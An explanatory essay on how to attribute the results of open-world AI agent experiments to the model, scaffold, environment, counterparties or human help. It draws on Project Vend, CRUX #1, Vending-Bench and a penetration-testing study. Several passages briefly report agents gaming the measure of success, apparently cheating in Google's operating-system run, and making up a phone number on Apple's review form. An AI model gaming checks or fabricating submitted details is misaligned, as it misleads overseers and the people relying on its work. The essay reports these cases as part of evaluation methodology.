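# Baselines, ablations and attribution in open-world agent experiments

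## The parts of an open-world agent experiment that can cause its result

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as sending emails, browsing the web, writing and running code, and spending money. Developers have mostly measured agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a program can grade. Since early 2025, researchers have also given agents single long tasks, some of them in live settings. In Project Vend, an agent ran a small shop in the offices of the AI developer Anthropic, and in CRUX #1, another took an iPhone app through Apple's App Store review. An open-world experiment is a test in which an agent pursues a long task in a live setting that the experimenters do not fully control.

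An open-world agent experiment usually produces one result that has several causes. In a hypothetical example, a research group gives an agent $1,000, a fridge and some shelves in the lobby of an office building. For eight weeks the agent chooses the stock, emails wholesalers, sets prices and answers customers in a chat channel, while a member of the group carries the boxes. The shop makes $600. The group wants to claim that its model can run a business, but a reader may reasonably ask how much of the $600 was due to the model.

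*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) named this family of tests and classifies them along five dimensions. The first is openness, which is whether the agent deals with live users, services or platforms, or works in a sandbox, a sealed environment that the experimenters can reset. The second is complexity and duration, and tasks at the open-world end would take a person days or weeks of interdependent steps. The third is the number of tasks, which is one or a handful, few enough for people to inspect each closely. The fourth is human intervention, which is whether people may step in during the run when the agent hits an obstacle that has little to do with the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. The fifth is the method of evaluation, which is mainly a close reading of the agent's logs rather than the average score a benchmark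 would report.

The shop falls at the open-world end of all five. Many real cases do not, and Kapoor and colleagues judge them by the overall pattern. They include a run in which Anthropic's model Claude played a Pokémon game and another in which Claude agents built a C compiler, although both took place in sandboxes. They exclude deployments whose main purpose was to get work done, unless someone has documented the agent's part systematically and in public. The amount of human intervention also varies widely. Of the ten evaluations in their survey, people only did the setup in five, monitored the run in two, and worked alongside the agent for at least part of it in three.

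### Five sources of one profit

The first possible cause of the $600 is the model, the trained network that produces the agent's text and decisions. Perhaps it detected that cold drinks sell out on Mondays, ordered more for those days and refused requests for discounts.

The scaffold may also have caused most of the result. The scaffold, which many authors call the "harness", is the software around the model: instructions, tools, memory, sub-agents, retries and stopping rules. If the shop's pricing tool rejects any price less than 20% above cost, a much weaker model might have earned about the same. When the software company Cursor set hundreds of agents to build a web browser, according to Kapoor and colleagues, a flat arrangement became only as effective as two or three agents, until a hierarchical one replaced it.

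The environment is everything the agent acts on other than people, such as websites, prices, platforms and physical stock. If the building's canteen had closed for repairs in the second week, hungry office workers would have bought from almost any shop in the lobby. A real example is vinext, a version of the web framework Next.js that a Cloudflare engineer rebuilt with Claude in about a week. Next.js already had thorough test suites, and an existing build tool supplied much of the functionality.

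Counterparties are the people or other agents that the agent deals with, and they can improve or worsen its result. Some customers may have paid far too much because they enjoyed buying from a machine, and a wholesaler may have offered generous terms on a first order. In Project Vend, *Wall Street Journal* staff hurt the result by talking the agent into giving its stock away.

The last part is the experimenters' help. Suppose that in the third week a member of the group saw the agent order 300 sandwiches with a shelf life of two days and cancelled the order, and that the shop would otherwise have closed at a loss. The survey contains one direct illustration of how much help can matter. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Without help, both agents failed and submitted solutions that gamed the measure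 of success. When a person guided one of them, Claude Code, it succeeded, and its network handled computations that its training had not included. The demonstration is small, but it varies the help while keeping the task the same.

The ledger shows $600 in each version of the shop. The real explanation would probably be a mixture of these sources, and the borders between them are partly a matter of convention. For example, a sentence about perishable goods is part of the scaffold if the group writes it into the instructions beforehand, but counts as help if someone types it during week three.

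### Outcomes and effects

It helps to write the result as a function of everything that went into it:

Y(model, scaffold, environment, counterparties, help)

For the shop, Y = $600 at one setting of the five variables. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) uses similar notation for simulated customer-service work, labelling each run by its model, task, scaffold and replication number. Those four labels are enough in a simulation because the task largely fixes the environment and the customer. For a live shop, the notation has to specify the environment and the customer separately.

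An effect is a difference between two such outcomes. The effect of the group's new model, compared with its old one, is

Y(new model, s, e, c, h) − Y(old model, s, e, c, h)

where the small letters stand for the same scaffold, environment, counterparties and help in both terms. The comparison with the old model is part of the definition. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, a standard statement of this way of thinking, insists that a cause has an effect only relative to some other cause. "The model earned $600" is therefore incomplete until someone names the alternative: an older model, a human shopkeeper, or an unattended vending machine.

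Keeping h the same takes some care. The cancelled sandwich order was a consequence of what the model did, and an older model might have needed six interventions, or none if it never ordered anything fresh. The group can therefore hold constant only the rule for stepping in. Similarly, it can recruit customers in the same way each time, but their behaviour will still respond to the agent.

The larger difficulty is that a single run shows only one of the two outcomes being compared. The shop ran for those eight weeks with the new model, so nobody can observe what the same eight weeks would have brought with the old one. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and describes two ways around it, both of which rest on assumptions that can't be fully tested.

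In what is called the scientific solution, the group runs the old model for eight weeks, then the new one, and assumes that the result does not depend on when a run takes place and that the first run does not affect the second. Both assumptions are easy to believe for a light switch but doubtful for a shop, where the second run may fall in the holiday season and customers remember which discounts they got during the first.

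The statistical solution is to estimate an average effect over many cases. The group opens shops in twenty buildings, randomly assigns the new model to ten of them, and compares the average profit of those ten shops with that of the other ten. This method requires twenty shops, and it can't establish the effect in any one building with certainty.

Even with a perfect reset, one run per model is not enough, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and a small early difference can change the course of a long task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, restores an identical starting state before every run. On one expense-reimbursement task, Qwen still scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third, while Gemini scored 0.10 on its first two runs and 0.70 on its third. Qwen therefore ranks above Gemini on the first run and below it on the third.

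Averages over many tasks vary less, though still more than single-run reporting suggests. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) covers ten runs each of six combinations of model and scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair problems. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation stayed above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from the choice of words. Variation was smaller in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a sandboxed test of agents that work with images and tools. Three complete reruns of two models gave standard deviations of 1.21% and 0.70%, too small to change the models' order. Both papers average over many tasks, but an open-world experiment has one task or a few, so the single expense report is probably the better guide to how much its result could vary. Y is best read as a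 distribution of possible outcomes, and an effect as the difference between the averages of two distributions.

### Terms of comparison

A baseline is the condition an experimenter compares the agent's result against. For the shop, it could be a student who runs the same shelves for eight weeks.

An ablation removes or disables one part of a system to see how the result changes, as when the group switches off the shop agent's memory and runs it again. Random variation can look like the effect of an ablation. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a chain of agents for identifying rare diseases. Its developers removed, one at a time, agents that run after the diagnoses are ranked and so cannot alter the ranking. The share of the 624 patients whose correct diagnosis ranked first still changed by as much as 2.5 percentage points, because every rerun called the ranking model again. If the removed agents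 could plausibly have affected the ranking, the same numbers would have looked like a modest effect.

A confound is something that changed together with the factor of interest and could explain the same result. If the group installs the new model in the week the canteen closes, the closure is a confound. Ablations can also introduce confounds. For example, removing a written plan from an agent's instructions removes guidance, but it also shortens the model's input. Zhang and colleagues controlled for length by comparing real plans with shuffled policy words of the same length. Agents with the real plan succeeded 7.17 percentage points more often (90% interval 1.15 to 13.36), a gap that text length cannot explain.

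Interaction is the case in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, a textbook on these methods, define it through joint interventions: an experimenter sets both factors, and the effect of the first differs according to where the second stands. In the shop, a bookkeeping tool might help a model that reads its accounts and do little for one that ignores them. With invented profits:

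| | Plain scaffold | Scaffold with bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | $100 | $150 |
| Newer model | $200 | $600 |

The newer model adds $100 in the plain scaffold and $450 in the scaffold with bookkeeping. The bookkeeping adds $50 with the older model and $400 with the newer one. Both changes together add $500, but made separately, each starting from the older model in the plain scaffold, they add only $150 in total. The remaining $350 appears only when the newer model and the bookkeeping are used together, so it can't be assigned to either one alone. When factors interact like this, there is no single correct figure for how much of the $600 is due to the model, however many runs the group does.

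Interference occurs when the condition given to one participant changes another participant's outcome. If the group puts two shops in the same lobby, one run by each model, a price cut in one takes customers from the other. Hernán and Robins point out that, with interference, the effect on one participant is not well defined unless we specify what the others received. The new model's profit next to a shop run by the old model, its profit next to a copy of itself, and its profit alone are three different quantities. Running the shops side by side removes the holiday season as a confound but introduces interference.

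### What open-world evaluations give up

Kapoor and colleagues concede most of these difficulties. They write that open-world evaluations cannot cleanly rank models, because evaluators run them only a few times and the variation between runs can exceed the difference between agents. Runs are hard to reproduce, and different groups using nominally similar tasks can get results that are not comparable. When people are allowed to intervene, it is harder to separate what the agent did from what they did for it. Logs help, but those of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so any reading of them may be incomplete.

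The internet changes between runs. An agent with web access may solve a hard problem by skill or by finding a published solution, and more solutions are published over time. Comparing last year's model with this year's therefore also means comparing agents that had access to different versions of the web. One example is AI Village, a project in which several agents have pursued public goals such as charity fundraising since April 2025. Its agents improved noticeably with the models of late 2025, but both the goals and the web changed over the same months.

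Kapoor and colleagues accept all this for two reasons. The first is realism. Developers can train precisely for tasks that a benchmark can specify and grade exactly, so high scores may overstate what agents do elsewhere. Low scores may understate it when an agent fails because of a CAPTCHA or a rate limit. The second reason is that they want to know what agents can do at best, since abilities that appear today only under favourable conditions may soon be common, and institutions need time to prepare. Measuring average performance takes many runs, which would be prohibitively expensive at about $20,000 per run for the C compiler or $1,000 for the iPhone app, but one run may be enough to show what an agent can do at best. For that purpose, helping the agent past incidental obstacles makes the test more informative.

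This is a good argument for claims that something is possible. One profitable run shows that some combination of model, scaffold, environment, counterparties and help can turn a profit, but it gives no reason to credit the model over the other four. Trying to bring out the best case with a tailored scaffold, friendly conditions and people on call adds more rival explanations. A single success is also a poor guide to the next attempt if the chance of success was low. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting, where feasible, the success rate per dollar or the chance of at least one success in a large number of attempts. For the shop, that would mean publishing the runs that lost money along with the one that made $600.

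## State the claim, then find the comparison it needs

People who put an agent in charge of a live shop can make several kinds of claim about the same eight-week run. The table lists five common claims and the comparison each one needs.

| Claim | Comparison it needs | What a single run leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An agent can do this | One documented success, with a record of all interventions and failed attempts | How often the agent would succeed again, and why it succeeded |
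| It does this as well as a person | A human operator with the same budget, tools, customers and time | Whether the task was easy, or so hard that a person would have failed too |
| Model A does it better than model B | Several runs of each model in the same scaffold and setting, with the same rule for interventions | Whether the gap is larger than the variation between runs of one model |
| This tool caused the gain | The same model with and without the tool, over the same period | Whether something else that changed at the time caused the gain |
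| The customers caused the failure | The same agent with different customers | Whether the agent would have failed with any customers |

Experimenters often compare an agent with a person when no person has done the task. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes Lukas Petersson, the chief executive of Andon Labs, which built and ran the shop in Project Vend with Anthropic, as saying after a year of the project, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." Anthropic had concluded the opposite in *Project Vend*, its report on the first phase, where it said its agent did worse than one would expect of a human manager. Petersson may be right, but neither source reports results from a shop that a person ran in the same office, so both conclusions rest on a guess about what a person would have earned.

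Comparisons between models need repeated runs because an agent in an open setting can spend its time in many ways. In *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a persistent survival game, an agent that spends much of a seven-hour run on a 37-piece shelter may have less time for dungeons. If each model plays only once, the ranking may depend on which projects the models happened to choose. The paper therefore calls for repeated runs with the game world and model version fixed.

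### When one success is enough

The claim "an agent can do this" implies a comparison with what would have happened without the agent, but sometimes that result is known in advance. In CRUX #1, the iPhone app experiment, no app would have entered Apple's review queue without an agent or a developer to write and submit it. A control group would have cost money only to confirm this, so the case that Kapoor and colleagues make for relying on one or a few runs works well here.

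This stops being true when the outcome could easily have happened anyway. Almost any manager could sell drinks from a full fridge in a busy office, so one profitable month is weak evidence that an agent can run a shop.

Human help also complicates the claim. In CRUX #1, the agent built and submitted its app in about 45 minutes, Apple's decision came ten days later, and people intervened five times. Four interventions involved Apple's block on automated clicks in sensitive dialogs, the approval step before release, or a scaffold crash. In the other, the agent could not find login credentials it had already been given, and a team member suggested reusing them. Kapoor and colleagues count only the credentials failure against the agent, and they acknowledge that excusing the crash was a judgement call. Whether the crash should count depends on the claim. It is weak evidence about the model, but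 it does count against a claim that the whole system can work unattended for ten days.

The run must also have achieved what the claim says. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing. The reviewers raised no substantive objections for the agent to answer, and the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form. The run therefore shows that an agent can get a simple, slightly defective app through an uneventful review. A claim that agents can deal with a rejection needs a run in which Apple rejects the app.

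Unreported failures are another problem. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. A group that runs it 20 times and publishes the one success can truthfully say that the agent can do the task, but the agent will probably fail when a reader runs it once.

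Google claimed in May 2026 that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues point out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines. Google re-ran the task after the agents appeared to cheat in an earlier run, but it did not say how many attempts it needed or whether people restarted or fixed anything in the final run. It also reported no check for copied code, although student-built operating systems are easy to find online. The success could owe a lot to the people who wrote the prompt, repeated attempts, unrecorded help or copied code. Rabanser and colleagues still count the run as evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. That seems generous, because Google describes software for killing and restarting stuck agents, and nobody outside the company knows how much human help the run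 needed.

### Project Vend, phase one

Phase one of Project Vend lost money, and readers soon had two explanations for the loss. For about a month in early 2025, one instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, sold goods from a small fridge and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices, message staff on Slack and email wholesalers. Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, acted as the wholesaler. A staff member jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, which started a fashion for metal cubes. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of them and priced them below cost.

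Anthropic thought many of the mistakes very likely happened because the model needed more scaffolding, meaning more careful prompts and easier-to-use business tools. It also expected better models to help. The programmer Simon Willison focused on the customers instead. In *Project Vend*, his blog post on the report, he wrote that he immediately wondered, when he read about the setup, whether staff could be trusted not to trick the machine.

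Some of the losses fit his explanation. Staff talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and got several items free, including a tungsten cube. But Claudius also didn't accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of the soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells online for $15, and it kept charging $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free. It would have missed easy profits even with honest customers.

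Either explanation could be tested. If missing tools were to blame, the same model with better tools should lose less money to the same staff. If the customers were to blame, the same agent should do better in an office where staff pay the listed price. Phase two improved the tools, but the model and the staff's behaviour also changed.

### Phase two

By December 2025 the shop was doing much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on phase two, says that weeks with losses had largely disappeared. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes the company's chart of weekly results, with heavy losses in April and May and steady profits from October onwards. The following things differed between the phases:

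| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 |
| Instructions | Make a profit, avoid bankruptcy | Also check prices and delivery times before quoting |
| Customer records | General notes | A dedicated system for tracking customers and orders |
| Purchase costs | Not always in view | Always in view |
| Web access | Search | Improved search and a browser |
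| Payment | No payment links | Links for collecting money before ordering |
| Agents | Claudius alone | Claudius, a "CEO" agent and a merchandise agent |
| Sites | One machine | Two machines in San Francisco, others in New York and London |
| Customers | Staff eager to test the agent | Staff beginning to tire of pressing for deals |

This list is incomplete, because Anthropic's report leaves out a change that Andon Labs' founders described on the podcast Latent Space. In phase one, a single running agent had to switch between all its conversations. In phase two, the team split it into parallel branches that each focused on one conversation and shared some memory with the others. The team also kept adjusting the system throughout, so there is no clean "before" and "after".

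The profit figures combine all the sites, so a profitable week in New York can hide a loss in San Francisco. A drop in the number of loss-making weeks overall does not necessarily mean that the original shop had recovered.

Andon Labs' earlier *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that none of the company's agents, which ran seven vending machines in several offices, had made a meaningful profit by late August. By then, two agents in one unnamed office had been working under a CEO agent for months, at least partly on Sonnet 4. This arrangement matches Project Vend's. If it was the same shop, the CEO, the merchandise agent and the first model upgrade were all in place before the steady profits began. Later changes would then be the more likely cause of those profits, though the earlier ones may have taken time to work.

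The same report shows how much the results could depend on human help. Andon Labs' staff sometimes reminded agents that they were supposed to make a profit, which they found worked well against a stream of exploitative requests. A person had to approve each purchase, which stopped an agent from reselling MacBooks for $5 each. Another agent held a "Happy Hour" at which it agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. By its own estimate, it had taken $40 in revenue for orders that would cost about $493,000 to fill, and it cancelled them after asking Andon Labs for guidance. Anthropic also says that the phase-two agents needed a great deal of human support, including help getting out of awkward situations with customers. Neither company reports how often people intervened each month, so a change in the amount of help is a possible confound.

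### The figures on the CEO

Anthropic gives its most detailed figures for the CEO agent, Seymour Cash, which it introduced to put pressure on Claudius and stop it from giving so much away. Afterwards, discounts fell by about 80% and free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

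It is hard to tell from these figures whether the CEO saved money, because they don't include starting counts or dollar amounts. Suppose the shop had been giving 100 discounts a month at $3 each and 20 refunds at $15 each, for a total of $600. After changes of the size Anthropic reports, it would give 20 discounts and 60 refunds, for a total of $960. But if it had started with only 5 refunds, the total would have fallen from $375 to $285. This hypothetical example leaves out free items and store credits, but it shows that the same percentage changes could either lose or save money.

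The comparison is also between two periods that differed in other ways. More sales would bring more refunds even without a CEO, and discounts would fall if staff got tired of asking for them. The 100 denials are better evidence that the CEO changed something, because in those cases Claudius had proposed to be lenient and Seymour stopped it. But Claudius may have forwarded some requests only because it had a boss to ask.

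### What the attributions rest on

Anthropic concludes that the business may have started making money in spite of the CEO. Besides the refunds and credits, it cites conversations in which Claudius and Seymour spent whole nights writing to each other about "eternal transcendence". It also argues that the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model. Andon Labs' founders agree that the CEO did not work as well as they had hoped, because Claudius would plead for a customer and persuade Seymour. This is good evidence that the CEO often failed to do the job its designers gave it. But nobody reports running the shop without the CEO for comparison, so the evidence doesn't show whether the shop would have earned more without it.

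The CEO's effect may also depend on the model. The founders told Latent Space that with newer models Claudius is less inclined to quote too low a price, so it has less need for a strict boss, and Seymour now handles new projects. If they are right, an estimate of the CEO's effect under Sonnet 4 would not carry over to a later model. One founder said they had explored such arrangements "too little".

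Anthropic is more positive about procedures. It says one of the most impactful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before replying to a request for a new product. Claudius then tended to quote higher prices and longer waits, and both were more realistic. The evidence here is a short, plausible mechanism. A higher quote leads fairly directly to a better margin, and it should be possible to check in the logs whether Claudius changed a quote after doing the research. But Anthropic gives no profit figures for this change alone, and it credits the research tools as well. The newer model may also have been better at following the procedure. In phase one, Claudius ran on Sonnet 3.7 and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days, so a written rule might have helped that model much less.

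Anthropic also considers the merchandise agent, Clothius, a success, partly because it left Claudius free to sell food and drinks. The evidence is mainly sales and margins. The Decoder reports that branded stress balls sold well at margins above 40%, while branded hats sold at a loss. Clothius also made a profit on some tungsten cubes, but this became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine. Part of the gain on the cubes came from that machine, which another shopkeeper could have used.

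Anthropic's evidence about the customers is its own observation that colleagues had begun to tire of pressing for deals. It lists this fatigue among the things that helped, and it later brought in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom to provide new adversaries. The fatigue could have had a large effect, since concessions to customers had caused much of the trouble in phase one, but the report gives no estimate.

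The Decoder goes further than Anthropic when it says that structure drove profitability more than "raw intelligence". Supporting that claim would require estimates of the scaffold's effect and the model's effect, with the scaffold's being larger. The office shop provides neither estimate, because the reports describe no period in which the newer model worked in the old scaffold or the older model in the new one.

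### The cost of separating everything

The most thorough approach would be a factorial grid, which runs every combination of the changes. A smaller grid could cover just six of them: the new model, the enforced procedures, the customer records, the visible purchase costs, the CEO and the merchandise agent. Each can be on or off, so there would be 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Running each for one month in a single shop would take five years and four months. Adding the browser, the payment links, the parallel branches and the reminder tool would bring the total to 1,024 months, or about 85 years.

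A full grid uses its runs efficiently because all 64 months help answer each question. To test the CEO, for example, the group could compare the 32 months with it to the 32 months without it. But Anthropic's staff changed how they treated the agent within months, and many of them would leave during the five years the grid would take. Spreading the grid over the four machines would cut the time to 16 months, but it would mix offices with different customers. Most of the combinations would also be of little interest. Few people need to know whether a merchandise agent helps Sonnet 3.7 when it has a CEO but no customer records.

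### Three contrasts that would have answered the main questions

Anthropic could have learned most of what it wanted to know from three comparisons with the finished phase-two shop.

To find out whether the new scaffold was necessary, Anthropic could have run Sonnet 4.5 for a month in the phase-one scaffold, in the same office and with the same rule for interventions. If the shop lost money with the old scaffold but made a profit with the new one, that would be evidence that Sonnet 4.5 needed the new one. If it made about as much with either, the new scaffold had added little. Anthropic would then need another month with Sonnet 3.7 in the old scaffold to see whether the newer model had made the difference or the staff had become easier customers.

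To test whether Seymour, the CEO, helped, the company could have removed it for a month and kept everything else the same. It could then have compared total profit after discounts, free items, refunds and credits. Counting only discounts would make a CEO look effective even if it had merely replaced them with refunds. The profit comparison would also show whether the shop had made money despite Seymour, at least with the model in use at the time.

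One month of each version would still be weak evidence. An agent's results can vary widely between two attempts at the same task, as the expense reports in *SaaS-Bench* showed, and one large order of metal cubes could decide a month's profit. Running the full shop, the shop without a CEO and the shop with the old scaffold for two months each would take six months. Alternating between them would keep tired customers or a holiday season from affecting only one version. Anthropic had machines in three cities, so it could also have introduced the changes at different times in different cities.

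Procedures are easier to test because they apply to each product request separately. The scaffold could randomly select which requests Claudius must research before quoting and which it may answer immediately. Anthropic could then compare the profit per request, counting lost sales as zero, and the gap between promised and actual delivery times. A busy month could provide dozens of comparisons or more, while switching the whole shop back and forth would provide one. But the branches share some memory and customers talk to each other, so a researched quote in one conversation may influence an unresearched one in the next. Anthropic could limit this interference by assigning the procedure by customer and keeping each group's quotes out of the memory Claudius uses for the other.

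## Set up a human operator as a baseline

Anthropic could not have learned from any of those three comparisons whether a person could have run the shop better. Finding that out requires a human baseline, which is a run with a person in the agent's place. Experimenters can set one up in two quite different ways.

A confined operator works under the same restrictions as the agent. For the office shop, she would sit in another building, where she couldn't see the fridge. She would have only the agent's messages, notes and account balance, and could act only through the agent's tools. If she reliably earned more than the agent, it would probably be because she made better decisions, since both had the same information and possible actions.

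A free operator works as people in that job normally do, so he could look at the shelves, phone the wholesaler and chat with customers. If he earned more than the agent, a company would know to put a person in charge, but his advantage might come from having a phone rather than from better judgement.

Suppose the agent earns $600, the confined operator $500 and the free operator $900. The agent did slightly better than a person with the same restrictions but much worse than an ordinary shopkeeper. If the two people are equally able, the $400 difference between their earnings is the value of ordinary access to the shop. The group might then gain more from giving the agent a camera than from buying a newer model.

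*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates a vending machine business in which a language model writes the suppliers' emails and a formula decides what customers buy. For the human baseline, one person took the place of the model being tested for five hours. That person worked in a chat window, read the same instructions as the model, and could use only the same tools.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) came closer to letting human operators work freely. It compared ten professionals with several agents at finding security flaws in a university's live computer network. People and agents got the same virtual machine, but the people could also work with graphical programs, which the agents handled badly. Because of this difference, the paper's own agent missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals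 found. Its text-based tools also let it find a flaw that all ten missed. The gap in scores therefore reflects differences in how people and agents worked as well as differences in judgement.

### Hiring and equipping the operator

Wei and colleagues' *Model evaluations need rigorous and transparent human baselines* (2025) reviews how researchers compare people with AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, cites the review for two common faults. Human samples are often too small to give a stable estimate, and some reports call a model better than the average human without defining how expert the humans were.

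McCaslin and colleagues also take several recommendations from the review. Researchers should use a power calculation to estimate how many participants they need to detect a gap of a given size. They should check whether their recruitment favours certain kinds of people, report the uncertainty in the human results, and give participants suitable time, tools and incentives. They should also disclose any changes to the human version of a test, since researchers sometimes shorten it to save money.

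Whom to recruit for the shop depends on the claim. "As well as a person" could refer to a student who has never ordered stock or to a manager with ten years in convenience stores. A member of the research group would be a poor choice for either, because they may know things the agent does not, such as that the wholesaler is really a colleague. Lin and colleagues recruited through referrals, professional organisations and calls in cybersecurity communities, then selected ten people using a questionnaire about their qualifications. These were real professionals, though people who volunteer for such a study may differ from the average professional.

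The group may have spent weeks adjusting the agent's instructions after watching it fail, while the human operator is new to the tools. A few days of practice would make the comparison fairer. The operator should also get any background included in the agent's instructions, such as the building's opening hours.

An agent can answer customers at any hour for eight weeks and a person can't, so the group has to decide what to count when matching their hours. It can give both the same eight calendar weeks and record how many hours the person works. If it wants to compare only their decisions, it could close the chat channel to both outside office hours.

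The human should start with the same $1,000 as the agent, but the operators also cost money. A person who earns the shop $900 but costs $1,200 in wages leaves it worse off than an agent that earns $600 and costs $300 to run. It makes sense to report profit both before and after the operator's cost, because the first figure shows how well the operator ran the shop and the second matters to someone deciding whether to buy the agent.

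Pay can affect effort. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes how METR, which tests the abilities of AI agents, offered human participants bonuses for completing software tasks and for finishing them faster than others. Lin and colleagues paid a flat $2,000, so participants earned no more for finding nine flaws than for finding three. For a shopkeeper, the obvious bonus is a share of the profit, though it may encourage more risk than the agent's instructions do.

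A weak human baseline can distort a claim about today's model much more than it distorts a forecast based on a fast trend. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a calculation that assumes well-motivated people would do about twice as well as METR's participants on its longest tasks. Under that assumption, Claude Opus 4.5 would have a time horizon of 35.9 minutes on a measure that compares the model's performance with people's, which the post calls far from human level. The estimated date of reaching human level would move only from early to late 2026. The factor of two is a guess.

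An experimenter has to decide whether human operators may use AI tools. METR excluded human attempts that used forbidden AI tools, which makes sense when the aim is to time unaided people. But many professionals now use AI at work, so a free operator without it is no longer working normally. If AI is allowed, the comparison is between an agent alone and a person with an AI assistant. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that tests of AI working alone and tests of human–AI teams answer different questions, and that the field too often asks only the first. An experimenter with money for several operators could test people with and without AI.

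The number of operators needed depends on how much people differ at the task, which nobody knows until several have tried it. Three shopkeepers would be enough to show whether one person's profit was typical. But if each works in a different building, a difference in profit could come from the building rather than the person.

People may treat a human operator differently from a machine. Anthropic's staff enjoyed persuading Claudius to give away its stock, and they would probably have been more considerate to a colleague whose bonus depended on the shop. To compare decisions, the confined operator could answer under the agent's name, so that customers keep trying the same tricks. This would deceive them, so the group would need ethical approval and should tell them afterwards. A free operator should deal with customers openly, because the way people treat a human shopkeeper is part of how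 human shops work.

The rule for interventions must also apply to the human operator. Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording when, why and how experimenters step in. If the agent may ask someone for advice about a bad order, the human operator should be able to ask the same person, and the experimenters should log requests from both.

### What one person's score can tell us

In Vending-Bench, every operator starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine. The score is final net worth, counting cash and unsold stock at wholesale prices. The human operator finished with $844.05. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,217.93 over five runs, and OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $906.86.

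Part of this gap may come from unequal time. Backlund and Petersson capped the models' runs at 2,000 messages, while the person worked for five hours and got through 67 simulated days, gaining about $5.10 a day. The o3-mini model gained about $4.70 a day over an average of 86 days of sales, so it may lead the person only because its runs were longer. Sonnet gained about $17 a day over 102 days of sales, so extra time is unlikely to explain its lead.

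On worst results, the person comes first, with $844 against $476 for Sonnet's worst run. But the person had only one run in which something could go wrong. If two operators are equally good, so that all six results come from the same distribution, the single run is equally likely to take any of the six ranks. It will beat the worst of the other operator's five runs with probability 5/6. For the same reason, the best of five agent runs will beat one human run five times out of six. With n attempts against one, the chance is

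n / (n + 1)

An agent with 19 attempts would therefore have a 95% chance of producing the best result without being any better than the person.

Backlund and Petersson acknowledge that one run cannot show how much people vary. They still expect people to vary much less than models, partly because the participant thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely however often they tried. This is plausible, since many of the models' collapses began when they assumed a delivery had arrived before it had, and a person could have waited for the email. But the participant was only giving an opinion about their own reliability.

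The participant also had no prior knowledge of the task, a condition Backlund and Petersson chose to match the models. They negotiated prices and tried a wide range of products but, unlike Sonnet, didn't notice that sales were better on certain days. Someone who had run vending machines for years might have expected that from the start. The $844 is best read as one beginner's score on a first attempt, and a claim that Sonnet beats people at this task would need more participants, including some with experience.

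### Ten professionals and two agent runs

Lin and colleagues' study gives a better idea of how much skilled people differ. They asked each professional for at least ten hours of work and scored every valid flaw by its technical complexity and severity. They ran their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in two configurations, one with a mixture of models and one with GPT-5 alone. They also scored three other combinations of scaffold and model, bringing the ranking to 15 entries.

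| Operator | Total score | Rank | Cost in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 111.4 | 1 | $2,000 |
| ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | 95.2 | 2 | $944 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 53.2 | 7 | $291 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 25.4 | 13 | $2,000 |

The best professional scored more than four times as much as the weakest. If Lin and colleagues had hired only one of the ten, chosen at random, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 would have had an even chance of outscoring that person. ARTEMIS with the mixture would have had a nine in ten chance, and in the remaining case readers would have concluded that humans are better.

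The ten people averaged 61.2, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41 to 82 if they are treated as a random sample of professionals, which they were not. The mixture's 95.2 lies above this range and GPT-5's 53.2 lies inside it. But each configuration ran only once, so we don't know whether 95.2 is typical of the mixture. If its scores varied as much between runs as the people's scores did, a study would need about 32 people and 32 agent runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference. Lin and colleagues say their samples were too small for adequately powered statistical tests.

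The scoring rule also gives more credit for complex flaws than professional practice usually does. This does not seem to have decided the result for the mixture, which would also rank second on severity alone and third on the number of valid findings. It is therefore reasonably safe to say that this run did better than most of these ten professionals.

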